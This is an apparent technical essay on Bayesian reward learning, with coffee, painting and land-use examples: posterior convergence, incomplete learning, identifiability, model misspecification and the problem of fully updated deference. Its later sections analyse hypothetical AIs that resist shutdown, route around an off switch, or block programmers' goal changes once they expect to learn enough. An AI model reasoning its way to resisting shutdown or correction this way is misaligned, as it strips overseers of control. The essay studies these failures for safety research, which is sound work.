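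The Bernstein–von Mises theorem describes the rate and shape of the convergence for a correct, smooth model with a finite number of parameters and a prior that has positive density near the truth. With enough data, the posterior approaches a bell curve centred on the best-fitting value. For a single parameter, its variance is approximately 1/(nI), where I is the Fisher information, which measures how well one observation distinguishes neighbouring values. In the off-switch example above, I is 1/4, so the theorem gives a variance of 4/n. The exact variance is 4/(n + 1). The difference comes from the prior and soon becomes negligible as n grows.

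The theorem also implies that a robot learns which option a person prefers much sooner than how strongly she prefers it. Suppose the robot is estimating how many points better coffee is than tea. If the gap is 1 point, it needs about 510 choices to bring the standard deviation of its estimate down to 0.1. If the gap is 5 points, she picks coffee 99.3% of the time, and the robot needs about 15,000 choices. It will know almost at once that she prefers coffee, but seeing her choose coffee repeatedly barely helps it distinguish a gap of 4 points from a gap of 6. A robot that has to weigh her coffee against her sleep or her money needs to know the size of the gap.

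### What the collapse depends on

These results guarantee a collapse in belief onto the true reward function only if four conditions hold:

- **The reward is fixed.** Both theorems treat old and new observations as evidence about the same thing, which they aren't if her preferences have changed.
- **The true reward function is among the candidates and has positive prior weight.** Bayes' rule works by multiplication, so a candidate that starts at zero stays there.
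- **The data can identify it.** If two reward functions predict the same behaviour in every situation the robot will see, the odds between them never change.
- **Informative data keep coming.** A robot that stops observing stops learning, and so, in effect, does one whose observations become less informative too quickly.

A long record of choices doesn't always satisfy the last condition. Suppose the owner chooses between drinks that differ by 1 point, then by 1/2, then by 1/3, and so on forever. Each choice gives the robot some evidence for A over B, but the average gains add up to only about 0.78 nats, or odds of roughly 2 to 1. Doob's theorem doesn't apply because the observations don't all follow the same rule. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) gives an example in which observations are independent but follow different rules, and the theorem's conclusion fails.

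### Why the robot seeks out evidence

An AI that can ask questions, or choose what to watch, partly controls how much data it gets. Good's theorem implies that it expects to gain from any answer that might change what it does, as long as getting the answer takes no time or other resources.

The expected gain from an answer grows with the number of decisions it will affect. With one room to paint and a penalty of 1 point per call, the painting robot stopped calling at 95% confidence. With N identical rooms, it would keep calling until its confidence reached 1 − 1/(20N), which is 99.95% for a hundred rooms. A system that makes similar decisions for millions of people would have reason to remove almost all of its uncertainty.

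Some researchers have built this relationship into their agents' rules for deferring. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) describes an agent called BoMAI that sometimes lets a human mentor choose its actions for a whole episode. The probability that it defers is proportional to how much it expects to learn about the world and how the mentor acts, up to a maximum of 1. The designers wanted this probability to decay to zero but still needed BoMAI to learn to earn as much reward as the mentor, which the paper calls "a surprisingly intricate task". The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) is more likely to defer when there is a greater possibility that its mentor could earn much more reward. Neither agent is uncertain about a reward function in the sense of an assistance game, but both have less reason to hand over control once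 they have little left to gain from the mentor.

### Stopping before the truth is certain

When asking questions has a downside, the robot can stop learning early. Suppose the coffee robot has to ask its owner which drink she wants, and her answers are as noisy as her choices were. The downside is large enough that the robot stops once it is 95% sure. Each answer moves the log-odds by 1 nat either way, so it stops when one drink is three answers ahead. This takes about six questions on average. The drink that is ahead is the wrong one with probability 1/(1 + e³), or 4.7%.

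The robot then serves that drink every morning. If it has the drink ready before she gets up, it no longer sees her choose one, so it may never get evidence of its mistake. It acts as if it knew which drink she prefers, but its belief hasn't collapsed to a point estimate, so an easier way of asking her could start it learning again.

Economists call this incomplete learning, and have studied it mainly in sellers who don't know how much customers will pay. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a seller who chooses from a finite set of prices and learns about a price only by charging it. Even a seller who follows the best long-run policy may never learn the true demand. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, extended this to a much wider class of problems, in which an agent can give up some reward now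 for information that may be worth more later. They found that under general conditions the agent's beliefs always settle, but even under the best policy they settle sometimes on the truth and sometimes not.

In an example from Harrison and colleagues, a seller considers two models of demand. At a price p, a customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p under the first and 0.8 − 0.3p under the second. The best price is 0.78 if the first model is true and 1.33 if the second is. At a price of 1, both models predict a sale half the time, so the seller learns nothing from the customer's decision about which model is true.

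Now suppose the seller always charges the price with the highest expected profit from the next customer. A seller who is two-thirds sure of the second model charges 1, learns nothing, and so charges 1 again. Sellers who start with other beliefs can drift towards this one. A seller who starts at even odds always reaches it if the second model is true, and reaches it half the time if the first is true. From then on, the seller loses about 6% of the available profit on every customer under the second model and about 8% under the first.

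The seller can avoid the trap by trying a different price whenever its belief comes close to two-thirds. In simulations with 2,000 customers, a seller using the best version of this rule earned less than one who knew demand from the start, by about the expected profit from four customers. With an experimental price of 1, the shortfall was at least the expected profit from 113 customers.

Some sellers avoid the uninformative price without trying to. In another of Harrison and colleagues' examples, that price is 0.95, but the most profitable price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as the seller's confidence in one model passes 54%. The seller therefore never charges 0.95 and learns the truth exponentially fast from ordinary sales. Aghion, Bolton and colleagues (1991) also found, in *Optimal Learning by Experimentation*, that details such as the smoothness of the payoff function largely determine whether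 an agent ever attains the highest payoff.

The painting robot can get stuck in the same way by choosing beige. The owner finds beige tolerable whether she loves blue or green, so the robot can't learn which she prefers from her reaction to a beige room. If it is 55% sure she prefers blue, can't phone her, and considers only the room in front of it, it will paint one room after another beige and stay 55% sure.

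A robot that planned ahead would paint a room blue to see how she reacted. It would score 1 point less in that room on average, because blue is worth 1 on average and beige 2, but it would then score 10 points instead of 2 in every later room. With an endless supply of rooms, the experiment is worth doing if the discount factor is above 1/9. The robot would learn which colour she likes without asking her, but there is a 45% chance that she would hate the blue room.

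## When the data cannot identify the reward, or the model is wrong

The robot stuck painting rooms beige could resolve its uncertainty with one experiment. But when candidate reward functions predict exactly the same behaviour, no amount of evidence can distinguish them. A robot can also become certain of the wrong reward function if the true one was never among its candidates or if its model of how people choose is wrong.

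### Different rewards, same behaviour

Suppose the coffee robot watches its owner walk from the hall to the kitchen and make coffee. It considers two explanations, with these rewards:

| Step | She wants coffee | She wants to enter the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Walk into the kitchen | 0 | 9 |
| Make coffee there | 10 | 0 |
| Leave without coffee | 0 | −10 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, going in and making coffee is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the first explanation and 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 under the second. Going in and straight out again is worth 0 under both. The robot could not learn which explanation is true by watching her in this house, no matter how long it watched.

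The second column comes from the first by potential shaping. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, and replace the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state. In the example, Φ is 10 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere. Over a whole history the added terms cancel in pairs, since each step adds the discounted potential of the state it reaches and the next step subtracts it again. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, which is the same for every policy. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping never changes which policies are optimal. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case, provided the process never ends.

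Her mistakes don't help the robot tell the two explanations apart either. Shaping shifts the value of all her options in a given state by the same amount, so a noisily rational owner would make the same errors equally often under both.

Ambiguity can also be partial. Suppose a robot gives even odds to two hypotheses about its owner, that she wants coffee or that she would be equally happy with any of three hot drinks, including coffee. If she never errs and makes a coffee, that action had a probability of 1 under the first hypothesis and 1/3 under the second, so the robot's belief in the first rises to 75%. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* calls this an inference ceiling and proves that when the observed action is also optimal for another goal, the robot's belief in the true goal after that observation stays strictly below 1, even as the human's error rate falls to zero. Seeing her make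 more coffees would raise the robot's belief above 75%, but if the two goals had exactly the same best actions, the belief would never change.

### How much stays ambiguous

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much freedom remains when the robot knows a person's choice probabilities perfectly. They assume a close relative of the noisily rational human. Let v be any function that assigns a value to each state, meaning the total she can expect from there on. Exactly one reward function then fits both her behaviour and those values:

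R(s, a) = β log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[ v(s′) ]

Her behaviour determines only the first term. In a house with 10 states and 3 actions in each, there are 30 rewards to find. The three choice probabilities in each state must sum to one, so they supply only 20 independent numbers. That leaves 10 degrees of freedom, one for each state, because each choice reflects both what she gets now and what she expects later, and the robot sees only the combination.

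Observing behaviour under different conditions can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a second owner has the same tastes but less patience, with a discount factor of 0.5. If she wants coffee, the trip to the kitchen is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to her. If she wants to enter the kitchen, it is worth 9, and even going in and straight out is worth 9 − 5 = 4. The robot can tell the explanations apart by how often she goes. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward function up to a constant. A known deadline can also do this if the reward doesn't change over time and her actions lead to sufficiently varied results. They warn that the calculation can be unstable, in which case small errors in the estimated behaviour become large errors in the reward.

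Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extended this kind of analysis to other sources of data. Assuming unlimited data and a correct model of the person, they proved what each source leaves open:

| What the robot learns from | What stays open |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
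| A noisily rational person's policy | Potential shaping, and how a reward is divided among an action's possible results |
| Noisy comparisons of complete histories | Shaping that treats all starting states alike, and rewards for steps nobody can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of histories | Only rewards for impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | The scale of the rewards, and in some environments much more |

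The last two rows are correct, though they look reversed. The robot can infer how far apart the options are in value from how often a noisily rational person errs, but it can learn only the order of the options from someone who never errs. The noisily rational person's errors lose this advantage if they follow some other pattern.

Whether the leftover ambiguity matters depends on what the robot will use the reward for. Skalse and colleagues call it harmless when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result for that use. If the robot only has to find the best policy in the environment where it learned, most data sources are good enough. Error-free comparisons are an exception when outcomes involve chance. A robot that knows she ranks latte above coffee and coffee above tea still can't tell whether she would prefer a guaranteed coffee to an even chance of a latte or a tea.

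Moving to a new environment is much riskier. Suppose builders swap the kitchen and the study. A robot that had assigned the 9 points to going through the left-hand door would now lead her to the study, and nothing it saw in the old house contradicts that reward. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever an action's results have changed, a reward function can fit all the old data and still give that action any value in the new environment. Their proof covers reward functions that depend on the next state as well as the current one. If a designer rules these out, this theorem no longer applies, but the ambiguity that Cao and colleagues found remains.

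Combining two data sources helps if each removes some ambiguity that the other leaves. Within a single environment, most sources leave similar ambiguities, so Skalse and colleagues recommend collecting data from several environments.

### Telling goals from mistakes

All of these results assume that the robot knows how its owner turns her goals into actions. Suppose she says she is on a diet but eats cake at midnight. Either she wants the cake and doesn't mean what she says, or she wants to lose weight and has trouble resisting. Both accounts explain what she did and predict what she will do tomorrow night.

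Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all her biases. The robot sees only the result, p(R). They point out that any reward function at all can explain any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, these pairs fit whatever she does:

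- She wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless of the reward.
- She gets a point for doing whatever she in fact does, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She loses a point for doing whatever she in fact does, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Observing her in more environments can remove the ambiguity from shaping, but not this one, because the planner can explain her behaviour in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy a robot follows, its shortfall is at least half the worst possible one under some reward function it can't rule out.

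Scientists usually handle this kind of problem by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. If a planner and a reward function fit her behaviour, applying the planner to the reward function produces that behaviour, so the pair can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each of the three absurd pairs needs only a few lines of code beyond a description of the behaviour, so they are among the simplest explanations available.

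An accurate account of her goals and biases is probably longer, because it has to record how strong each bias is and when it operates. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann can't prove that the accurate account is longer, because nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable account, so they call the claim a conjecture.

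One part of their argument doesn't need the conjecture. Negating both the planner and the reward function in the correct pair produces a description of a woman who wants the opposite of everything she really wants and is systematically bad at getting it. This description predicts the same behavior and is hardly any longer, so the robot can't use simplicity to decide whether to help her or do the reverse.

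People do make such judgements about each other, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake, which they didn't get from observing behaviour alone. Looking inside the decision process might supply some of what behaviour leaves out. In their example, Alice calls a bet in poker with a hand that only four tens could beat. She may want the money, and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably doesn't have four tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and think from his confidence that he does have them. The goals are exact opposites and the call fits both, but the reasoning behind it would differ. To tell which reasoning she used, an observer would still have to know what the signals in her brain stood for.

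### Doubt that never changes a decision

This ambiguity doesn't make a robot's belief collapse. The coffee robot can stay at 50% on each of its two explanations indefinitely. While it works in the same house, the doubt has no effect, because the same policy is optimal under both explanations and under their average. If the builders are coming, the doubt matters, and the robot has reason to ask her whether she wants coffee or just likes being in the kitchen. A reward function that one kind of data can't identify may be easy to identify with another.

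The two hypotheses in Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair predict the same answer to every question, so no further observation can change the robot's probabilities. Suppose the robot assigns 80% to her wanting R and being good at getting it, and 20% to her wanting −R and being bad at getting it. The mean reward is 0.8R − 0.2R = 0.6R, which ranks all policies exactly as R does. An agent that can learn nothing more acts on the mean, so the robot behaves as if it were certain she wants R, even though it still assigns a 20% chance to her wanting −R.

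If the robot assigns 50% to each hypothesis, the mean reward is zero everywhere, so the robot has no reason to prefer one action over another. Her off switch doesn't help, because pressing it would mean that the action was bad for her under one hypothesis and good for her under the other. The robot's uncertainty is greatest in this case, but it doesn't make the robot cautious.

Assuming that people are noisily rational avoids this problem by ruling out the reversed pair and others like it. But that assumption is itself normative, and psychologists have documented many ways in which it is false.

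### Certain of the closest wrong answer

The statistician Robert Berk proved in 1966 that when every candidate is false, the posterior concentrates, under fairly general conditions, on the candidate whose predictions come closest to the data, or on the set of candidates that tie for closest. The closest candidate is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, which is the average evidence per observation, in nats, favoring the truth over that candidate.

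Suppose a person picks coffee 70% of the time. One candidate predicts 60% and the other 90%. The divergences are

0.7 log(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.4) = 0.022 nats,
0.7 log(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.1) = 0.154 nats,

so each choice favours the first candidate by 0.132 nats on average. After 100 choices, 70 of them coffee, that adds up to 13.2 nats, or odds of about 540,000 to 1. The robot is almost certain of a candidate that is false, and nothing in those odds tells it so.

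The winning candidate is the one that best predicts the owner's behavior, but it can be far off about what she wants. Suppose she likes tea half a point more than coffee, but out of habit she takes whatever is in front of her, which is usually coffee, so she ends up with coffee 60% of the time. A robot that ignores habit and considers only two possibilities, that she likes coffee 1 point more than tea or 1 point less, gains an average of 0.2 nats of evidence per drink for the wrong one. After 100 drinks, the robot will typically put the odds that she prefers coffee at nearly 500 million to 1.

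If she has no preference and chooses at random, the two candidates tie, but the robot's log-odds still wander away from zero as the difference between the number of coffees and teas grows by chance. After 10,000 drinks, there is about a 94% chance that the robot is more than 99.9% sure of one candidate or the other. Given enough time, it will become just as sure of the opposite one. A designer who thought to add "no preference" to the list of candidates would solve the problem.

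### An off switch and a sign error

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, applied the same worry to shutdown. In his game, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ points, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The human knows θ, but the robot starts out considering both values equally likely. The human gives an order from which the robot should be able to infer θ.

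In 10% of cases, however, a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. It then expects either 2 or 54 points, both better than the safe option, and takes the risk whatever she orders. In half of those cases θ is 1 and she loses 50 points, which contributes −2.5 to the average result. All the other cases together can contribute at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so no strategy of hers can make the average positive.

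Carey then lets her order the robot to shut down before it does any damage. The faulty robot has no incentive to obey, because shutdown is worth 0 and it still expects 2 or 54. Even if it is completely unsure about θ, its uncertainty does not cover the fault. It treats her order as evidence about θ, but no value of θ would make shutting down worthwhile.

The obvious fix is to hard-code obedience to the shutdown order. She can then order the safe action first, and order shutdown if the robot disobeys, which scores 0.9 points on average. This works until the robot finds a route that avoids the point where she can give the order. It will take that route because it knows that people occasionally press the button by mistake.

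Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes healthy robots shut down too, so they do no work. Giving it exactly the reward it would have earned by continuing is only slightly better. The human then keeps control if the robot loses slightly more reward than it gains by avoiding the button, but not if it can gain even a trivial amount by using the button's parts for something else.

Carey argues that a value learner can guarantee obedience only if it is "uncertain about all things that could possibly matter", which is far beyond any practical computation. He would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers could check thoroughly and that would work even if the rest of the system were full of errors. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on LessWrong, replies that any method can fail if implemented wrongly, but accepts that some methods are more fragile than others. This is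 a fair defence of the theory of assistance games. But people want an off switch mainly for when something else has gone wrong, and Carey's game shows that this kind of deference can disappear in exactly those cases. He chose the 10% error rate himself, so the game doesn't show how often this would happen.

### Features the robot doesn't know about

Milli and colleagues tested less extreme errors in their simulation of a robot that learns from a person's orders. They gave the robot a list of features that either left out some the person cared about or included extra ones that made no difference to her.

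Extra features did little harm. The robot obeyed more often than it would have with the correct list, still did better than a robot that always obeyed, and eventually learned to ignore the irrelevant features. Missing features made it obey less often than it should have, and sometimes it did worse than if it had always obeyed. Suppose a cleaning robot has no concept of noise, and its owner tells it to sweep instead of vacuuming late at night. Vacuuming is faster and cleans better, so the robot concludes that she is being irrational, when the real problem is that its model leaves out noise.

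The researchers also gave the robot the wrong value of β. A robot that planned with the single most likely reward function still took the same actions, because a wrong β multiplies all the estimated weights by the same number and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The ideal Bayesian robot was less robust, since β determines how quickly evidence outweighs its prior. Milli and colleagues see this as an argument for the simpler method. That argument is awkward for anyone who wants uncertainty to make robots cautious, because the simpler method uses a point estimate, and the point-estimate robot in Benavoli and colleagues' experiment never deferred.

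### Detecting a bad model

The simpler method allows a test for missing features. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot using this method will follow a person's first order whenever some set of preferences would make that order the best one. To use this result, the robot obeys for the first ten rounds and checks, for each order, whether it would have chosen the same action if that order were its only evidence. If it often would not have, its list of features is probably incomplete, and it keeps obeying indefinitely. In simulation, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and about as well when none were. The researchers know of no equally simple test for the ideal Bayesian robot.

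Carey found a case where this test fails. Suppose a robot can't distinguish two actions, one good and one bad, and always performs the bad one when it means to perform either. A human keeps ordering the good one. Because the robot treats both as the same action, it predicts her orders perfectly and passes the test. Then it starts acting on its own and performs the bad action every time. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will never shut down when she orders it to.

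Another test looks for inconsistency in the comparisons that developers use to train language models. The standard model says that the log-odds of choosing one answer over another equal the difference in their rewards. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, argues that they also depend on how carefully people look, so that

log-odds = default + attention × difference in reward.

If 60% of raters prefer one answer, the log-odds are about 0.4. The answers might differ by 0.4 points, if raters give the difference their full attention, or by 4 points, if they give it a tenth as much because the flaw is hard to spot. The labels alone are not enough to tell whether the answers are nearly equal or one has a serious problem that few raters noticed. For the same difference in points, raters who give a tenth of the attention must also provide about a hundred times as many labels to show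 which answer is better.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose A is the best of three answers, B is second and C is worst, and raters compare each pair 100 times. A beats B and C 53 times each, because its advantages are subtle. B beats C 73 times, because that difference is obvious. The majority prefers the better answer in every pair. But when raters compare every pair equally often, the standard model ranks answers by total wins, so it places B, with 47 + 73 = 120 wins, above A, with 53 + 53 = 106. More data of the same kind would only make the model more confident that B is best.

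Adding the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A reveals this error. If each answer had a single reward, the reward differences would cancel and the sum would be zero. Here the sum is 0.12 + 0.99 − 0.12 = 0.99. Xing applied this test to votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two language models, and found inconsistencies too large to be sampling noise.

The test misses any bias that behaves like a reward. If raters consistently favour answers in a familiar format, the model adds the bonus for format to each answer's score, and the sums still come to zero. Developers also can't learn from a failed test which answer people would prefer if they looked carefully. To find out, they need to get raters to notice more, or use other signals. In a separate dataset of visual comparisons, Xing found that response times revealed something about the size of a difference that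 single choices did not.

### Small errors with large effects

No model of human behaviour is exactly right, so it matters how accurate the model has to be. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines which errors each standard model can tolerate. If a person's true reward function produces her behaviour through one process but the robot assumes another, then with enough data the robot settles on a reward function that would have produced her behaviour under the assumed process. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* gives an example in which the robot assumes a constant discount factor, but the person discounts hyperbolically, so she cares much more about a day's delay starting now than about one starting next month. She might plan to save money but spend it when the time comes, and the robot would have to attribute the change to something in the reward.

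In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) derived exact conditions for when the error in the inferred reward function stays below a chosen limit despite a misspecified model. They concluded that very mild misspecification can make this error very large.

This can happen, for example, with Cao and colleagues' formula, because it contains the logarithm of a probability. Suppose the owner leaves the stove on once in 1,000 evenings, but the robot's model of her forgetfulness is slightly off, so it reasons as if she would deliberately leave it on once in a million evenings. The two probabilities differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but with β at 1, they imply rewards that differ by 6.9 points.

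A large error in the reward doesn't necessarily lead to bad behaviour, as potential shaping shows, but even a small error can do harm. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) constructed an example in which a reward function slightly confuses what a person wants for its own sake with what she wants as a means to something else. Optimising it produces poor results by her true reward function. They add that a common approach to reward learning can cause this confusion.

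In the kitchen example, suppose coffee is worth 10 points, but the robot has also learned to give half a point for entering the kitchen, because its owner always goes there first. The robot now has to make the coffee itself, with a discount factor of 0.99, and the task ends when the coffee is made. Entering the kitchen and making coffee is worth 0.5 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.4 points. Walking in and out of the kitchen forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99²), or about 25 points, so the robot never makes the coffee. The shaped reward in the first table gave far more for entering the kitchen, but it didn't cause this problem because it also subtracted 10 points for leaving without coffee.

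Researchers have tried to reduce these errors by adding known biases to the model of human behaviour by hand, or by learning that model from data. Armstrong and Mindermann's result limits the second approach, because a system that learns the planner and the reward function together needs some assumption to separate them. They call one attempt a promising first try. It starts from a noisily rational planner and adapts it to fit a person who makes systematic mistakes.

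### If there is no single utility function to find

*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects, more basically, that people may have no single utility function to discover. A person might care about honesty and kindness without a fixed rate of exchange between them. In that case no single reward function captures her values, so the designer couldn't fix the problem by adding more candidates to the robot's list. By Berk's theorem, a robot with enough data would still become confident in whichever candidate best predicted her behavior.

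Some evidence supports this view. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's judgements of their own values changed with the order of the questions. The inconsistencies in the Chatbot Arena votes are further evidence, since no single score per answer can reproduce them. Neither finding is conclusive. Xing's model produces the same inconsistencies from people who have a single reward function but attend to some comparisons more than others.

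The best reply is that a robot can often help someone without finding her utility function. By Skalse and colleagues' standard, ambiguity is harmless if the same action is best under every remaining candidate. The same reasoning applies if the candidates are different things she values, such as honesty and kindness, which both count against forging her signature. Benavoli and colleagues' robot applies this idea by learning several utility functions for one person.

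The reply is weaker where her values conflict. The robot could average the utility functions with fixed weights, but that would give her a single utility function with trade-offs she never chose. It could treat the weights as unknown and ask her about them, but if she has no settled weights, her answer may depend on how it asks. Or it could leave the choice to her without trying to resolve the conflict, but that only works when she is there to decide.

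## The argument that deference ends once learning is complete

A robot that lets its owner switch it off does so because she knows something it doesn't. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that this also gives the robot a reason to find out what she knows. Once it has learned that, it has no further reason to leave decisions to her. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference, where a "fully updated" AI is one that has learned all it can about what people want. The standard statement is *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital.

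### Three goals and an off switch

Suppose a town puts an AI in charge of a piece of land. The AI thinks the town is equally likely to want farms, a forest or a reservoir there. A plan scores one point for each percent of the land it gives to the use the town wants. The argument needs goals that conflict like this, because otherwise the AI could carry out a plan that did well under all of them.

In this argument, the AI also believes that the townspeople act on what they really want, whichever goal that is, and that they would do fairly well without its help. Suppose they would score 60, because they work more slowly than the AI.

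The AI starts clearing the land for farms, then sees its programmers walking towards the off switch. They would have left it alone if the town wanted farms, so it drops that goal and gives the other two 50% each. It now has five options:

| What the AI does | Town wants a forest | Town wants a reservoir | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on with farms | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plant only forest | 100 | 0 | 50 |
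| Build only a reservoir | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Do half of each | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Shut down and leave it to the town | 60 | 60 | 60 |

It does best by shutting down. To put this generally, let U₂ and U₃ be the utility functions still in play, which do the same job here as reward functions. Let m be the outcome the AI would choose to maximise their average. Let v₂ be what people would bring about by themselves if U₂ were correct, and v₃ what they would bring about if U₃ were. The AI prefers shutdown to its other four options whenever

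½U₂(m) + ½U₃(m) < ½U₂(v₂) + ½U₃(v₃).

People can be much less capable than the AI and still satisfy this inequality, because they aim at the right goal while the AI has to guess or compromise. In the town's case, if k equally likely goals remain, the AI's best option scores 100/k on average. The townspeople therefore need to score only a little over 10 if there are ten goals, and a little over 0.1 if there are a thousand. A real AI would presumably consider many goals, which makes the argument for deference look strong, but the argument is weaker when there are few. In Arbital's example, an AI is sure that people want either paperclips or staples, and filling the universe with half of each would probably score better, on average, than anything people would do.

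### The option missing from the table

The AI could also avoid shutdown, watch the townspeople until it knew whether they wanted a forest or a reservoir, and then use all the land for whichever they wanted. This is worth 100 points minus a deduction for finding out. If the deduction is 10 points, the AI expects 90, compared with 60 for shutting down.

The off-switch game has no such option, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch. They also leave two extensions to future work: a game with several rounds and a robot with a misspecified model. Yudkowsky's argument depends on both, because the extra rounds give the AI time to use what it learns and the misspecified model makes the result bad for people.

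An AI can stop deferring long before it is certain, so replying that the learning never ends does not fully answer the argument. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a passage on Russell's proposal which says that the machine "will never achieve complete certainty". But Yudkowsky says that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence worth gathering, just as the painting robot stopped phoning its owner at 95% confidence.

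For this reason, *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, a LessWrong discussion, advises people who rely on an AI's uncertainty to consider its expected information gain instead. This is the average divergence, in nats, between the AI's current beliefs and its beliefs after a further period of observation. It can be zero even when the AI is very uncertain.

The total gain also has a limit. An AI that starts with a million equally likely reward functions needs log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats of information, to single one out, so it can't expect to gain more than that over its existence. On average, it will therefore make at most about 1,400 observations from which it expects to gain a hundredth of a nat or more.

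### Acting now on what it will know later

An AI that can plan ahead may stop deferring before it has learned anything. Suppose the scores in the table are for one year's use of the land, and the AI must watch for two years to learn, leaving the land idle. Over T years, shutting down is worth 60T. Staying on to learn is worth 100(T − 2), which is more than 60T if T is greater than 5.

If the AI cares only about the coming year, it shuts down, because 60 points is better than the 50 it could get by guessing. If it cares about the next 20 years, it expects 1,800 points from staying on and 1,200 from shutting down, so it resists the programmers today. In both cases, its beliefs are split evenly between a forest and a reservoir. With no fixed end date, it resists if its yearly discount factor is above about 0.77.

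This is consistent with the fact that Bayesian learners can't expect their beliefs to move in a particular direction. The AI can't predict that it will settle on the forest, or it would favour the forest already. But it can predict that it will settle on one or the other and will want to be running when it does. Staying on is better in both cases, so the AI doesn't have to wait to find out which is true.

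Arbital supports this step with two premises, which it calls efficiency and Bayesianism. If people can predict that an AI will eventually want to run things without interference, an AI that reasons at least as well as they do can predict this too. A Bayesian that can foresee a conclusion acts on it immediately. The entry adds that the AI may not have to be superhuman, since a highly capable person, or perhaps even a less capable reasoner, could predict what it would eventually learn.

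The same reasoning applies if the programmers want to change how the AI learns. Suppose they realise that the town wants a wetland, which isn't on the AI's list of goals, and try to add it. The AI uses the goals already on its list to compare its future with and without the change. A wetland is worth nothing under any of those goals, so if the AI predicts that the change would lead it to create one, it will resist. It has no more reason to accept the change than the tidying robot had, even though that robot had only one reward function.

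### Why hiding the answer doesn't help

A designer might try to prevent this by making the AI believe it can't learn the town's goal by watching. Yudkowsky argues that this belief also removes the AI's reason to defer.

Let q be the probability that the townspeople are pursuing what they really want. If the AI shuts down, it expects 60q points. If it stays on, sees what they are pursuing and does the same thing more efficiently, it expects 100q, minus any points lost by watching. If q is 90%, it expects 54 points from shutting down and 90 from staying on, before subtracting that loss. If q is 50%, the AI learns nothing by watching, but it can expect 50 points by guessing and only 30 by shutting down. As people's behaviour becomes less informative, leaving things to them and copying them lose value in the same proportion.

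The designer could instead assume that people would act the same way whichever goal was correct, so their behaviour would reveal nothing about the goal. Deferring to them would then be attractive only if that action did well under every remaining goal. But if such an action exists, the AI can probably find a better one of the same kind and carry it out itself. If no observation could show which goal was correct, the AI would act on the mean of its distribution, as it does whenever it has nothing left to learn.

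According to Arbital's entry, an AI that kept deferring would also have to believe that its conclusion about the goal would still be worse than the programmers', even after it had taken everything into account, including their attempt to stop it. It's hard to build an agent that believes this, because an ordinary Bayesian treats the attempt as one more piece of evidence, updates on it, and then trusts the updated belief. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes the aim as something like humility, in which the AI accepts that its formula for learning from the programmers might be wrong in a way it couldn't express as a further probability to average over.

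Yudkowsky's entry compares this to the Death in Damascus puzzle. Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that he will die in whichever city he chooses, Damascus or Aleppo. Whichever city he concludes is safe, his conclusion is evidence that he is wrong. The entry suggests the puzzle as a starting point for research because some nonstandard decision theories can represent it well, but does not claim that any of them solves the problem.

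### Whether the AI will learn the right goal

None of this would hurt the town if the AI ended up with the right goal. It would resist shutdown and then produce the forest people wanted, scoring 100 instead of the 60 they would have managed.

Shah's main reply is that if the true reward function is among the AI's candidates with enough weight, and the AI reasons well, it will treat an attempt to shut it down as strong evidence that it is doing something wrong, and stop. By the time it has narrowed its candidates to one, it has the true reward function, which is by definition the right thing to optimise. It might still disable its off switch, but only because it knew better than people did what would be good for them. Shah therefore attributes the problem to misspecification. He doesn't conclude that reward uncertainty is enough, since people want an off switch partly to protect them from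 a misspecified model, and uncertainty over the wrong candidates can't provide that protection.

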